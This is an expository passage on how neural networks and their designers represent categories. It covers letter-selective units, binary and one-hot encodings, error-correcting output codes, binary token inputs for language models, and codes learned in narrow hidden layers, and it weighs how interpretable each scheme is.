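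The explanation is incomplete because letter units, which are local for letters but compositional for words, have the same pairing problem as colours and shapes. "Ban" and "cop" turn on the same six letters as "bop" and "can". The letter units alone cannot distinguish these lists or represent word order, so the networks must also have used other information in the hidden layer.

Removing units one at a time showed the same thing. Without a given letter unit, the network failed on an average of 25 percent of the words containing that letter and almost none of the other words. Removing the most selective unit, which scored 0.99 for the letter "i", had no effect, but removing a unit that scored only 0.42 for "i" made the network fail on every word with an "i". Martin takes such partial losses as a sign that the selective units belong to a distributed code.

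Botvinick and Plaut defended distributed codes against the catastrophe in 2006, arguing that their model, on which these networks are based, copes with ambiguous sums by learning which sequences are likely. Bowers and colleagues accept this for small vocabularies, but point out that a preference for familiar sequences hurts performance on new words, as it did in their network trained on lists from 30 words.

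The most serious challenge came from Martin's doctoral thesis, also at Bristol. Martin repeated the 2014 task with 40 similar networks and found no unit with selectivity above 0.5 and no effect of list length. Networks made of LSTM units, a more powerful recurrent design, correctly recalled 98 percent of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, yet none of their units separated the words containing a particular letter from the rest, even by the smallest margin. Untrained networks had about as many selective units as trained ones with the same kind of starting weights, and one untrained unit reached 0.498 for a word. Martin's replication was not exact, because networks with the original optimizer and starting states failed to learn.

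The noise formula makes Martin's result less surprising. With random patterns on 200 units and a 300-word vocabulary, a threshold of 0.5 gives almost no false detections for three-word lists and about one per seven-word list. Training can produce better patterns than random ones and a better readout. The task therefore probably does not require local codes, although the original training method may have favoured them.

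Garagnani objects to both studies because the networks were trained to hold several words at once. He argues that a real test would combine items that the network had learned separately. Garagnani favours networks modelled more closely on the brain, in which each item develops its own, mostly separate group of cells.

Martin reviews later work that found selective units in networks trained on ordinary text. Some of these units fit the idea that holding information for a long time encourages selectivity. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found units in a language model that track whether a distant subject is singular or plural. Removing them damaged subject-verb agreement over long distances but not short ones. The superposition catastrophe does not explain why other networks have selective units for short-range features such as word endings.

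Even a very selective unit may duplicate information that the network holds elsewhere. Radford and colleagues found that one of 4,096 units predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed that unit from a replica of the network, accuracy fell only slightly. Random groups of 100 other units usually predicted sentiment better than that unit did alone.

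## Binary encodings chosen by the designer

A designer chooses how a model's inputs and outputs represent categories, but can't directly set the code in a network's hidden layers. For example, the designer has to turn city names into numbers before a regression can use them, and turn a classifier's output numbers back into a class. One-hot codes are the usual choice for both inputs and outputs. Binary codes are shorter, and because the designer knows every pattern, they can work out exactly how these codes affect a model's readability.

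### Categories as input columns

Suppose a retail chain wants to predict daily sales in 16 cities. The two most popular encodings, according to the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), are one-hot (here, one column per city) and *ordinal*, which numbers the cities and stores the numbers in one column. The ordinal column imposes an order that the cities don't have. *Binary encoding* writes the same number in base 2 and gives each digit its own column, so city 6 becomes 0110. If the chain numbered its cities in the order the shops opened, the result is a dense code in which each column has a 1 for eight unrelated cities.

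*Hashing* doesn't need a numbered list of cities. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text, and the number picks one of a fixed set of columns. This works for new cities, but different cities can get the same column, in which case the model receives the same input for both. With 16 cities and 16 columns, each city has a 62 percent chance of sharing its column with at least one other.

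A neural network can instead use a *learned embedding*, a table with one row of numbers per category, which training adjusts along with the other weights. Looking up a row is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot code by a trainable matrix. Cities that affect sales in similar ways can end up with similar rows. Single columns of the table usually mean nothing, because rotating all the rows and adjusting the next layer's weights to match would give the same predictions.

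*Target encoding* replaces each city with its average sales in the training data. It uses only one column and is easy to read. However, two cities with the same average get the same value, and averages for rare categories are unreliable unless the designer pulls them towards the overall average.

Two encodings for messy text, such as job titles with typing errors, produce short codes and have similar designs, but differ in readability. Both break each entry into short strings of letters. *Min-hash encoding* fills each column by applying a different hash function to every string and keeping the smallest result, with 30 columns by default. Similar entries get similar codes, but the values in them have no obvious meaning. *Gamma-Poisson encoding* looks for groups of letter strings that tend to occur together and gives each group a column. Bueno and Vanschoren (2026), in *Robustness of AutoML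 on Dirty Categorical Data*, call it interpretable because each column corresponds to a topic made of pieces of the original entries.

### What the coefficient of a binary column means

Say fifteen of the cities sell 100 items a day and Leeds, which is city 6, sells 180. A linear regression on the four binary columns has five parameters, one per column plus an intercept, to describe sixteen city averages. With equally many observations per city, least squares sets each coefficient to the average of the eight cities with that bit on, minus the average of the eight with it off. Leeds raises the average of its own eight by 10, so the fitted equation is

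predicted sales = 105 − 10*b*₁ + 10*b*₂ + 10*b*₃ − 10*b*₄

where *b*₁ to *b*₄ are the digits of the city's number.

The equation does not single out Leeds. It predicts 125 for Leeds instead of 180, 115 for the four cities whose codes differ from Leeds's by one bit, and 85 for city 9 (1001), which has the opposite code. The coefficients also depend on the numbering, and all four would have been +10 if Leeds had been city 15. The equation explains 4/15, or 27 percent, of the variation between cities. This is also the average for any sixteen values numbered at random, because four columns can capture four of the fifteen independent ways in which sixteen averages can differ.

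The poor fit and the poor readability have separate causes. Adding every product of two, three or four of the bits gives the equation sixteen parameters, which lets it fit all the cities perfectly but means the code is no longer compact. It is still unreadable, because if we write the bits as +1 and −1, the extra sales in Leeds appear as a coefficient of +5 or −5 on each of the fifteen columns.

Other encodings with fifteen columns and an intercept also fit perfectly, and their coefficients have clear meanings. One-hot encoding with a baseline city compares each other city with the baseline. *Deviation coding* compares each city with the average of all cities, and *Helmert coding* compares it with the average of the cities after it in the list. *Efficient Representations for High-Cardinality Categorical Variables in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that many such encodings are linear transformations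 of one another and should in theory yield the same results. A designer can therefore choose the encoding whose coefficients give the comparison they want.

### Trees and attribution scores

A decision tree predicts by asking a series of yes/no questions, each about one column. It can isolate Leeds with one question if the columns are one-hot, two if the column is ordinal (is the number above 5, and is it below 7?), and four if the columns are binary. Separating eight chosen cities from the other eight takes eight questions with one-hot columns. With binary columns, it takes one question if a single bit separates the two groups, and up to fifteen otherwise. A tree that uses binary columns can therefore be smaller or larger than one that uses one-hot columns, depending on how the cities are numbered, but a reader has to translate each of its paths back into a list of cities.

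Attribution scores, which divide a prediction among the input columns, run into the same trouble. A common kind, the *Shapley value*, reveals the columns one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages the changes over all possible orders. Suppose a model predicts all sixteen cities correctly and the cities are equally common, so that its average prediction is 105:

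| City | Code | Prediction | Shapley values of the four bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds (6) | 0110 | 180 | +18.75, +18.75, +18.75, +18.75 |
| York (7) | 0111 | 100 | +4.6, +4.6, +4.6, −18.75 |
| Bath (9) | 1001 | 100 | −1.25, −1.25, −1.25, −1.25 |

York and Bath have the same sales, but their explanations look completely different. York's first three bits get positive scores because they match those of Leeds, and its last bit gets a large negative score because it rules Leeds out. The scores reflect how the code narrows down the list of cities, so the chain can't learn anything about its shops from them.

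This is easy to fix by adding up the four scores, which gives +75 for Leeds and −5 each for York and Bath. These are sensible scores for "city" as a single input. If the model also uses other inputs, the attribution method should reveal the four columns together. The designer of a tabular model knows which columns belong together, so a compact input code need not make the explanation worse.

### Encoder benchmarks

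Benchmarks of encoders measure accuracy, not readability, and they show that the two don't always go together. The broadest comparison is *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification* (Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm, 2023), which covers 32 encoder configurations, 50 datasets, five kinds of model, four quality measures and three tuning methods, with 64,000 planned evaluations. Overall, one-hot, binary, sum coding (the same as deviation coding) and weight of evidence (a form of target encoding) ranked significantly higher than the rest. The same four led for logistic regression alone, but no encoder was significantly best for single decision trees.

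Many of the datasets have very few categories per column, which makes binary encoding's success less surprising after the sales example. This benchmark numbers categories from 1, so three categories get the codes 01, 10 and 11. Two columns and an intercept give three parameters, enough to fit three averages exactly. Four categories get three columns, so their averages can also be fitted exactly. In 13 of the 50 datasets no column has more than four categories, and in 27 none has more than 15. Matteucci and colleagues also applied one encoder to all columns of a dataset and left out neural networks. An earlier paper reported that one-hot clearly beat binary on a bank marketing dataset with logistic regression, whereas Matteucci and colleagues found binary only slightly worse. *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (2024) warns that binary encoding sometimes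 does far worse than one-hot.

Newer tests focus on columns with many categories. In *Interpretable versus Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on 590,540 transactions with eight such columns. Five of the methods supplied inputs to the same model, with the same fixed settings. CatBoost, a tree-based learner with its own way of handling categories, scored highest, with 0.822 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.035.

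CatBoost shuffles the training rows and replaces each category with the average outcome for that category in the earlier rows. It re-encodes the data several times during training. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) also found that CatBoost did better at predicting the run times of computing jobs from user, group and program identifiers. It explained 24 percent of the variation, against 11 percent for the best conventional model, which used target encoding. Both comparisons change the learner along with the encoding, and CatBoost was tuned in the job study, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the encoding. *TabPrep* (2026) concludes that no single encoding can express every kind of effect a category can have.

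### Class labels as codewords

A designer can give each output class a binary *codeword*, rather than have a network learn the codes, and train one yes/no predictor for each bit. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, proposed making the codewords longer than needed to tell the classes apart, so that the classifier can still identify the right class when some of the predictors are wrong.

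Their method treats classification as sending a message over a noisy line. The predictors produce a string of bits, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest codeword, meaning the one that differs from the string on the fewest bits. If any two codewords differ on at least *D* bits, this corrects up to

⌊(*D* − 1)/2⌋

wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With that many errors or fewer, the string is still closer to the correct codeword than to any other. In a one-hot code *D* is 2, so it can't correct any errors.

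For four classes, their recipe for short lists gives this codebook:

| Class | Codeword |
| --- | --- |
| cat | 1111111 |
| dog | 0000111 |
| car | 0011001 |
| truck | 0101010 |

Any two codewords differ on exactly four bits, so the code corrects one error. Suppose a picture of a dog produces 0100111, with the second bit wrong. This string differs from "dog" on one bit, from "cat" and "truck" on three, and from "car" on five, so the answer is still "dog". If the last bit is wrong too, the string is 0100110, which is equally close to "dog" and "truck".

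Correction only works if the predictors make different mistakes. Predictors trained on two identical columns would learn the same task and usually make the same mistakes. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore also require that no column be the same as another or its opposite. The codebook above uses all seven useful ways of splitting four classes in two. The fifth column separates animals from vehicles, the second groups cats with trucks, and the third groups cats with cars.

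Such odd groupings improved accuracy. With decision trees, error-correcting codes did significantly better than a single multiclass tree on six of eight datasets and no worse on the other two. One task was pronouncing English words letter by letter, for which earlier researchers had designed a code with meaningful bits:

| Output code for pronunciation | Decision trees | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
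| Meaningful bits | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| One predictor per class | 68.6% | 72.9% |
| Error-correcting code | 74.3% | 74.9% |

Codes with meaningful bits did worst partly because their designers often add a bit just to separate two similar classes, which then differ only in that bit.

However, the individual predictors become much more complicated. For recognizing printed letters, a tree that detected one letter had 242 endpoints on average, but a tree for one bit of a 207-bit code had 1,606. All the trees for the long code together had 332,383 endpoints, compared with 2,353 for a single multiclass tree. The trees are large because each has to learn an arbitrary group of letters. Compactness can't be the cause, since the code is much longer than a one-hot code, which would need only 26 bits. Dietterich and Bakiri advise against the method where people need to understand the trees.

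Dietterich and Bakiri also varied which class got which codeword. Five random assignments of a 61-bit code all scored between 73.3 and 73.8 percent on the pronunciation task, so they concluded that the assignment doesn't matter. In *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023) evaluated all 3.6 million possible assignments for datasets with ten classes, by training a predictor for each of the 512 distinct ways of splitting the classes into two groups (counting the trivial one) and combining the predictors. With a random eight-bit codebook and linear predictors, accuracy on handwritten digits ranged from about 77 percent for the worst assignment to 88.5 percent for the best.

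The good assignments gave similar codewords to similar classes. Researchers had disagreed about this, and some preferred to give similar classes very different codewords to make them harder to confuse. Evron and colleagues found that giving similar classes similar codewords works better because it makes the individual bits easier to learn. For the digits, the predictors' average training loss accounted for 78 percent of the variation in accuracy between assignments.

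The two studies are compatible. Five random draws are unlikely to include the extremes, and a 61-bit code can correct many more errors than an eight-bit one, so hard bits do less damage. Evron and colleagues also saw the most variation with their shortest codebook. When a code can correct few errors, which pattern each category gets affects how well a model can learn the code. It also affected which groups a linear readout could select.

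### Predicting words as bits

Language and translation models usually choose each word with a *softmax* layer, which computes a score for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In 2017 this required a lot of computation in translation systems. In *Neural Machine Translation via Binary Code Prediction* (2017), Oda, Arthur and colleagues assigned each word a number and replaced the softmax layer with one that predicts the bits of that number. A vocabulary of 65,536 words needs 16 bits, so the output layer does 1/4,096 as much computation.

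On its own, this seriously lowered translation quality, partly because a single wrong bit produces a different word and partly because the network predicts each bit independently. Suppose the only two possible words have the codes 0110 and 1001 and are equally likely. A softmax can give each word a probability of one half. But each bit is on in one code and off in the other, so independent predictors give every bit a probability of one half, which makes all sixteen four-bit codes equally likely. This is the superposition catastrophe again, but with two candidates for one word instead of two items present together.

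Oda and colleagues improved the method in two ways. They kept a softmax for the most frequent words and used bits only for the rest, and they added an error-correcting code that expands 16 bits to 44. Most of the new bits show whether the number of 1s among five nearby original bits is odd or even. With both changes, translation quality between English and Japanese approached that of the full softmax, while the output layer used less than a tenth of the memory and translation on CPUs ran five to ten times faster.

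### Language models with fixed binary inputs

Modern language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. They first look up each token's row in a learned embedding table. In two preprints, Andrey Bochkov tested whether a model can do without this table. The smaller of the two is *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026).

The method numbers every token and writes the number in base 2, which requires 16 bits for 65,536 tokens. The model takes 1,024 input values, so the method repeats the 16 bits 64 times, which adds no information and no trainable parameters. When a layer of weights multiplies this input, the copies of each bit combine, and the result is the sum of one learned vector for each bit that is 1. A normal embedding table can adjust each token's vector separately, whereas here all 65,536 tokens share 16 vectors at this step. Later steps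 are nonlinear and mix in information from the surrounding text, so the network can still learn to treat each token differently.

Bochkov trained three versions of a model with about half a billion parameters, each from three random starting points. The first used a learned table, and the second used the plain binary codes. The third scrambled the codes with a fixed, reversible rule that computes each new bit from the old ones by exclusive-or, sometimes flipping the result. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The average perplexity on new text was 2.44 with the learned table, 2.36 with plain codes and 2.39 with scrambled codes. Runs of the same version differed by more than 4 percent, so this is best read as a tie. The scrambled version also trained on slightly less text.

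The larger study, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), trained models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Its vocabulary of 49,152 tokens also needs 16 bits, which the method repeated 128 times to fill 2,048 inputs. Besides plain and scrambled codes, Bochkov tested two variants of the plain version. The "extra layer" model uses about two-thirds of the saved parameters for a 25th layer. The "normalized" model rescales the codes so that every token's input vector has the same length, except token 0's, which is all zeros. Without rescaling, tokens with more bits on have longer vectors, and a typical vector is about 35 times as long as a row of a learned table at the start of training.

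| Test | Learned table | Plain codes | Scrambled | Extra layer | Normalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 57.79 | 52.40 | 51.44 | 52.85 | 53.34 |
| ARC-Easy | 66.04 | 61.53 | 60.73 | 63.47 | 64.39 |
| PIQA | 72.69 | 70.51 | 71.16 | 70.46 | 71.49 |
| LAMBADA | 47.72 | 42.75 | 42.29 | 42.85 | 44.52 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible of four continuations of a passage. ARC-Easy contains school science questions. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two solutions to an everyday physical problem would work. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage without being given options. All five models scored close to chance on two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those results are little help in judging the codes.

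All four binary models learned to use language, but the model with the learned table scored higher on each of these tests. Its lead over the plain-code model grew between about halfway through training and the end, from 3.3 to 5.0 points on LAMBADA and from 4.8 to 5.4 on HellaSwag. By the halfway point, it had already passed the plain-code model's final scores on both tests. Normalizing the codes closed about a third of the final gap on LAMBADA without adding any parameters, so part of the disadvantage came from the magnitude of the inputs rather than the bits themselves.

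The evidence is thin. Both preprints are by the same author, and the larger study trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between the binary models may be chance. The smaller study repeated its runs but found no clear gap. Its models also differ from the larger ones in size, data, vocabulary and training time, so it is unclear why the learned table did better only in the larger study. All the models keep a full learned table at the output, with separate weights for each token. The larger study's input table takes 384 MiB and the binary codes take 3 MiB, but many models use one table for both input and output, so binary input codes would save them no memory.

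The result shows that a network can learn meanings even when its input codes don't contain them. In the plain codes, two tokens may share fifteen bits because their numbers are adjacent, while a word and its synonym may share almost none. Many tokenizers do give common tokens low numbers, which would make the leading bits a rough guide to frequency. But scrambling spreads that information over several bits, and it lowered the larger model's score by only about one point on HellaSwag and half a point on LAMBADA. The network must therefore build most of its representation of a token after the input.

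Hidden neurons may act as linear readouts, each detecting a token or a group of tokens from the 16 bits and adding a suitable vector through its outgoing weights. Early layers could then rebuild part of the missing table, but no single layer could give every token its own neuron, because each layer has 8,192 hidden neurons for 49,152 tokens. Bochkov did not look for this mechanism and says that the results do not locate meaning in any particular layer.

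It is also unclear whether it matters that the codes are binary. Bochkov lists several controls that would help settle this, including a learned table with only 16 numbers per token and fixed random numbers in place of bits. If random numbers worked equally well, the result would be about fixed inputs in general.

Neither preprint tests interpretability. The input code is easy to specify but hard to read, which doesn't show whether the layers above it are readable. Researchers could test this by training the same linear probes, such as probes for parts of speech, on every layer of a binary model and of its counterpart with a learned table, using untrained copies of both as controls. If the probes did equally well on both trained models after the first few layers, an unreadable input code would have little effect on how readable the rest of the network is.

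## Codes that networks learn in narrow hidden layers

Designers can influence the code in a hidden layer by limiting the layer's size. If the layer has fewer units than there are items, the network has to learn a code more compact than one unit per item. In the 1980s, researchers trained networks with such layers on small tasks to see which codes they would learn.

### The 8-3-8 encoder

In the *encoder problem*, a network receives one item as a one-hot pattern and must reproduce it at the output using only a few hidden units. The 8-3-8 version has eight items and three hidden units, just enough to give each item its own three-bit code. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, chose the problem because it is clear what a good solution looks like but hard to find one.

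Their network was a *Boltzmann machine*, whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted inputs. Two groups of eight units were connected only through the three hidden units. All weights started at zero, so no pattern stood for any item before training. The network found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs and seven codes in the other four. Finding seven took a median of 210 learning cycles, and finding all eight took 1,570.

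The learning rule pushes items toward different codes. When two items share a code, the network often turns both on at once if it runs without input, even though the two never appear together in the training examples. The rule then makes the two items' units inhibit each other, and their codes gradually become different.

Ackley and colleagues also gave the network a spare unit, with three hidden units for four items. It quickly found four different codes, then always kept changing them until any two differed on at least two units. An error in one unit then produces an unused pattern instead of another item's code, though the individual units still have no meaning of their own.

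Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations*, solved the same problem with *backpropagation*, which calculates how each weight affects the output error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Their hidden units could take any value between 0 and 1. One network learned these codes:

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
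| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Half of these codes aren't binary. Networks often found solutions with only 0s and 1s, but the task doesn't require them. If we plot the codes in three dimensions, the four items with unit 2 on lie at the corners of one face of a cube, and the other four lie at the midpoints of the edges of the opposite face. No item lies between the others, so a linear readout can still select each one. But we can't read unit 1 as a yes or no for items 1 and 6.

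Intermediate values also let a network encode *N* items with fewer than log₂ *N* units. In another experiment in *Learning Internal Representations*, four patterns had to pass through a single hidden unit, which learned to take the values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. One unit could in principle encode any number of items this way, but as the number grows, the values get closer together and harder for the next layer to tell apart.

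### Why the encoder's bits mean nothing

Suppose the eight items are four animals and four vehicles, and the network has learned a strict three-bit code. Nothing in the training makes one of the bits mean "animal". The total error is a sum over the eight items, and each item's target is its own one-hot pattern. If two items exchange codes, along with the weights that produce and read them, the total error stays the same. All 8! = 40,320 ways of assigning the eight three-bit codes to the items therefore have the same total error. Reordering the units or swapping "on" and "off" in any of them gives 3! × 2³ = 48 versions of each assignment, which leaves 840 assignments that group the items differently.

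Each bit divides the items into two groups of four, and there are 35 ways to do this. If the starting weights don't favour any item, all 35 are equally likely. The chance that one of the three bits separates the animals from the vehicles is then 3/35, or about 9 percent. A linear readout of all three bits can separate them in 20 percent of cases.

The distances between codes are just as arbitrary. In a full three-bit code, each item differs from three others by a single bit, and those three could be any of the other items, so the codes closest to the cat's could all belong to vehicles.

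### The family-tree network

Hinton's family-tree network also passes one-hot items through a narrow layer, but its hidden units were partly readable. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained it on two families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve people in three generations, and the two trees have the same shape. The network receives a person and a relation and has to turn on the output unit for each person who fits. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, it should turn on two units, because Colin has two aunts.

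The input has 24 units for the people and 12 for the relations, which are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The person units connect only to one group of six hidden units, and the relation units connect only to another group of six. Both groups feed a layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. All information about the input person therefore has to pass through six units.

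Each of the two families has 52 combinations of a person and a relation that have an answer, making 104 in total. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of them, going through the set 1,500 times, and then tested it on the other four, all of which it got right.

One of the network's six units mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded which branch of the family they belonged to. None of these properties appears in the one-hot input. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had a code similar to that of their Italian counterpart. The network had enough units to memorize each person separately, since five on/off units can give 24 people distinct, arbitrary patterns.

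These properties are useful because they help determine the answer. The answer always has the same nationality as the person in the question. A father is one generation older, and a nephew is one generation younger. As with the "red" unit for coloured shapes, a few connections from a nationality unit and a generation unit can apply these rules to all 24 people. With arbitrary codes, the network would have no basis for answering the four test questions. The sex of the person in the question matters much less, because the relation already determines the sex of the answer.

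The family tree also removes almost all of the freedom to relabel items that makes the encoder's bits meaningless. Of the 24! (about 6 × 10²³) ways to relabel the people, only two leave the list of facts unchanged. One keeps everyone in place, and the other swaps each person with their counterpart in the other family. No others work because people's relations identify them within their family. Colin, for example, is the only English man with both an uncle and a sister, and a chain of relations from him identifies each other member of his family.

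The evidence is limited because the test had only four questions, and Rumelhart and colleagues describe only three of the six units in this way. They also deliberately made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2 percent after every update, so that only useful connections stayed large.

### Which distinctions a network learns

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how the properties of items shape a hidden code. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, which learn to predict each item's properties from a one-hot input. They used *singular value decomposition*, which breaks the table of items and properties into independent contrasts and gives each one a strength, called its singular value.

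Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. The strongest contrast covers what all four share and has a singular value proportional to √7, or 2.65. Next comes animals versus plants with √3, or 1.73, followed by canary versus salmon and oak versus rose with 1 each. The time needed to learn a contrast with singular value *s*, starting from a very small strength ε, is proportional to

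(1/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

so the network learns to tell animals from plants before it can tell a canary from a salmon. If it has only two hidden units, it keeps the two strongest contrasts and never learns the difference between the canary and the salmon.

In the encoder problem, each item has only one property, and no other item shares it. All eight singular values are therefore equal, so the theory does not predict which contrasts a narrow layer will keep.

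However, the theory doesn't predict that individual units will be readable. Saxe and colleagues show that when the weights start small, the task determines the hidden code only up to an arbitrary rotation. A rotation preserves the distances between items but changes the activation of every unit. The canary will be closer to the salmon than to the oak, but the difference between animals and plants may be spread over all the units. The family-tree network is different because its units level off at 0 and 1, so a rotated code would not work equally well. This and the shrinking weights may explain why single units encoded some of its contrasts.

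### A classifier whose last hidden layer becomes binary

Image classifiers have one-hot targets, like the encoder, but some of their inputs are more alike than others. A picture of a cat looks more like a picture of a dog than a picture of a truck. These similarities could give the hidden code some structure, even though the labels don't encode them.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, obtained nearly binary codes with a training objective that did not explicitly require them. They inserted an extra linear layer just before the layer that computes the class scores, and added a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared activations. The penalty pulls all activations towards zero, while the classification objective pushes different classes apart. They started with a weak penalty and increased it by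 5 percent after each pass through the training images, until it reached a hundred million times its initial strength.

By the end of training, all training images of a class had almost the same activations. Each unit took only two values, one positive and one negative, at about the same distance from zero. To check this, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli fitted two bell curves to each unit's activations and divided the distance between the peaks by the curves' average width. They used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred:

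| Extra layer | Units (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100) | Separation of the two values | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 94.5% / 77.2% |
| No penalty | 64 / 128 | 2.2 / 1.3 | 94.5% / 76.8% |
| Penalty | 64 / 128 | 19.8 / 31.8 | 95.0% / 78.0% |
| Penalty, narrow | 16 / 32 | 30.7 / 44.4 | 94.8% / 77.4% |

The binary layers didn't reduce accuracy, but the small gains are uncertain because the experimenters used the test images to choose among learning rates. Fooling the binary models took changes to the image roughly 25 to 55 times as large as for an ordinary classifier, although Sbailò and Ghiringhelli describe the gain as more than a hundredfold.

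These codes are binary but not always compact. For ten classes, even the narrow layer has 16 units, while a one-hot code needs ten and the shortest binary code needs four. Only the narrow CIFAR-100 layer is much shorter than a one-hot code, with 32 units for 100 classes, although a binary code could use as few as seven.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli don't examine which classes share a value on a given unit, and they say they can't explain why the codes become binary. CIFAR-100 could be used to test whether the bits follow familiar categories, because its classes come in 20 groups of five, such as flowers or fish. A unit that assigned its two values to classes at random would give all five classes in a group the same value 1/16 of the time, or in 1.25 of the 20 groups on average. If the real units kept many more groups together, their bits would at least partly follow familiar categories.

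The distances between codes may not be informative either. When training continues long after a classifier has learned its training images, the average activations of the classes tend to become equally far apart, a process called *neural collapse*. If this process completes, the code for "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck". The narrow layers remained further from equal spacing, because equidistant points are harder to place on the corners of a hypercube with few dimensions. The remaining differences in distance could reflect which classes look alike, but the study doesn't test this.

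### Twenty bits for a thousand classes

In *LLC*, Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues (2021) learned much shorter codes. They used 20 bits for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, where at least ten are needed to give each class a different code. Their method first learns the codewords and then trains the network to predict them.

In the first stage, each class has 20 adjustable numbers, whose signs form its codeword. The network computes 20 activations for an image, then scores each class by multiplying each activation by the corresponding sign in the codeword and adding the results. Ordinary training can't adjust the codewords, because a tiny change to a number almost never changes its sign. The method therefore computes the scores with the signs but calculates the adjustments as if it had used the numbers themselves, which is called a *straight-through estimator*.

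The second stage fixes the codewords and applies the error-correcting method of Dietterich and Bakiri, with one network predicting all the bits. Kusupati and colleagues compared the learned codewords with random ones and with two sets derived from an existing classifier:

| Source of the 20-bit codewords | Different codewords | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1,000 | 66.9% |
| Classifier's image features and labels | 813 | 57.0% |
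| Classifier's output weights | 969 | 69.2% |
| Learned | 1,000 | 74.6% |

A standard classifier with 2,048 real-valued activations reached 77 percent. The network could learn arbitrary codewords for a thousand classes, but choosing the codewords together with the network added almost eight percentage points with the same number of bits. Evron and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reassigned codewords by hand. The two derived sets also lost accuracy because some classes shared a codeword, which makes those classes impossible to tell apart.

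The distances between the learned codewords carry some information about which classes are similar. Kusupati and colleagues took the first 50 ImageNet classes, all animals, and repeatedly merged those with the most similar codewords. The resulting tree separated birds from amphibians and put lizards close to crocodiles. For each class, they also ranked the other classes by similarity, once using the 20-bit codewords and once using a standard classifier's 2,048 numbers per class. The two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.3, compared with 0.005 for random codewords. This measures agreement with another network, not with a human taxonomy. They didn't compare the tree with WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet's classes come, because WordNet's categories can have any number of branches while their tree always splits in two.

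The individual bits were much harder to read. For two of them, Kusupati and colleagues show the images to which the network most confidently assigned each value. Neither bit corresponds to an obvious attribute, though they say that bits often separate closely related classes. They list the difficulty of reading the bits as a limitation of the method, but say that a deeper analysis might find some meaning.

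Distances between codewords can reflect how similar the classes are even when individual bits have no clear meaning. Suppose a bit has the same value for nearly all birds. This helps to keep their codewords close together, but the bit can also have that value for trucks and mushrooms, as long as other bits tell them apart from birds. The best description of the bit is then "birds, trucks or mushrooms". A compact code can rarely avoid such combinations, because a bit that was on only for birds would be off for most classes and convey much less than one bit of information.

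### Binary layers with more units

A wider binary layer has less need for such combinations. Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, made the last hidden layer of several image classifiers binary. Each unit multiplies its input by an adjustable slope, adds 0.5, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Training rewards steeper slopes, so the unit's output gradually becomes binary. On ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy was 56.7 percent with its original last hidden layer of 4,096 units and 56.1 percent with the binary layer.

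This code is dense as well as wide, with 42 percent of its activations on. Even so, Wu and colleagues found units that were on for all images of some classes and off for all images of others. Some of these units separated broad categories, such as animals and artificial things. Others made no sense from the class labels alone, but when Wu and colleagues looked at the images, these units seemed to respond to simple visual patterns such as repetition, square shapes or rough textures.

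So single units can be readable even when they have only two values and many are on at once. One possible reason Wu and colleagues found readable bits where Kusupati and colleagues didn't is that Wu and colleagues used many more units, and 4,096 units leave room for bits that each follow one visual property. But the two studies used different networks and training methods, and neither measured what share of its bits had a clear meaning.

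## Codes whose bits have names

When a network learns a code, researchers look for meanings in the bits afterward. Designers can instead decide what each bit means first and then describe every item in those terms. Linguists have done this for speech sounds since the early 1950s, and some of their codes are close to the minimum length.

### Features of speech sounds

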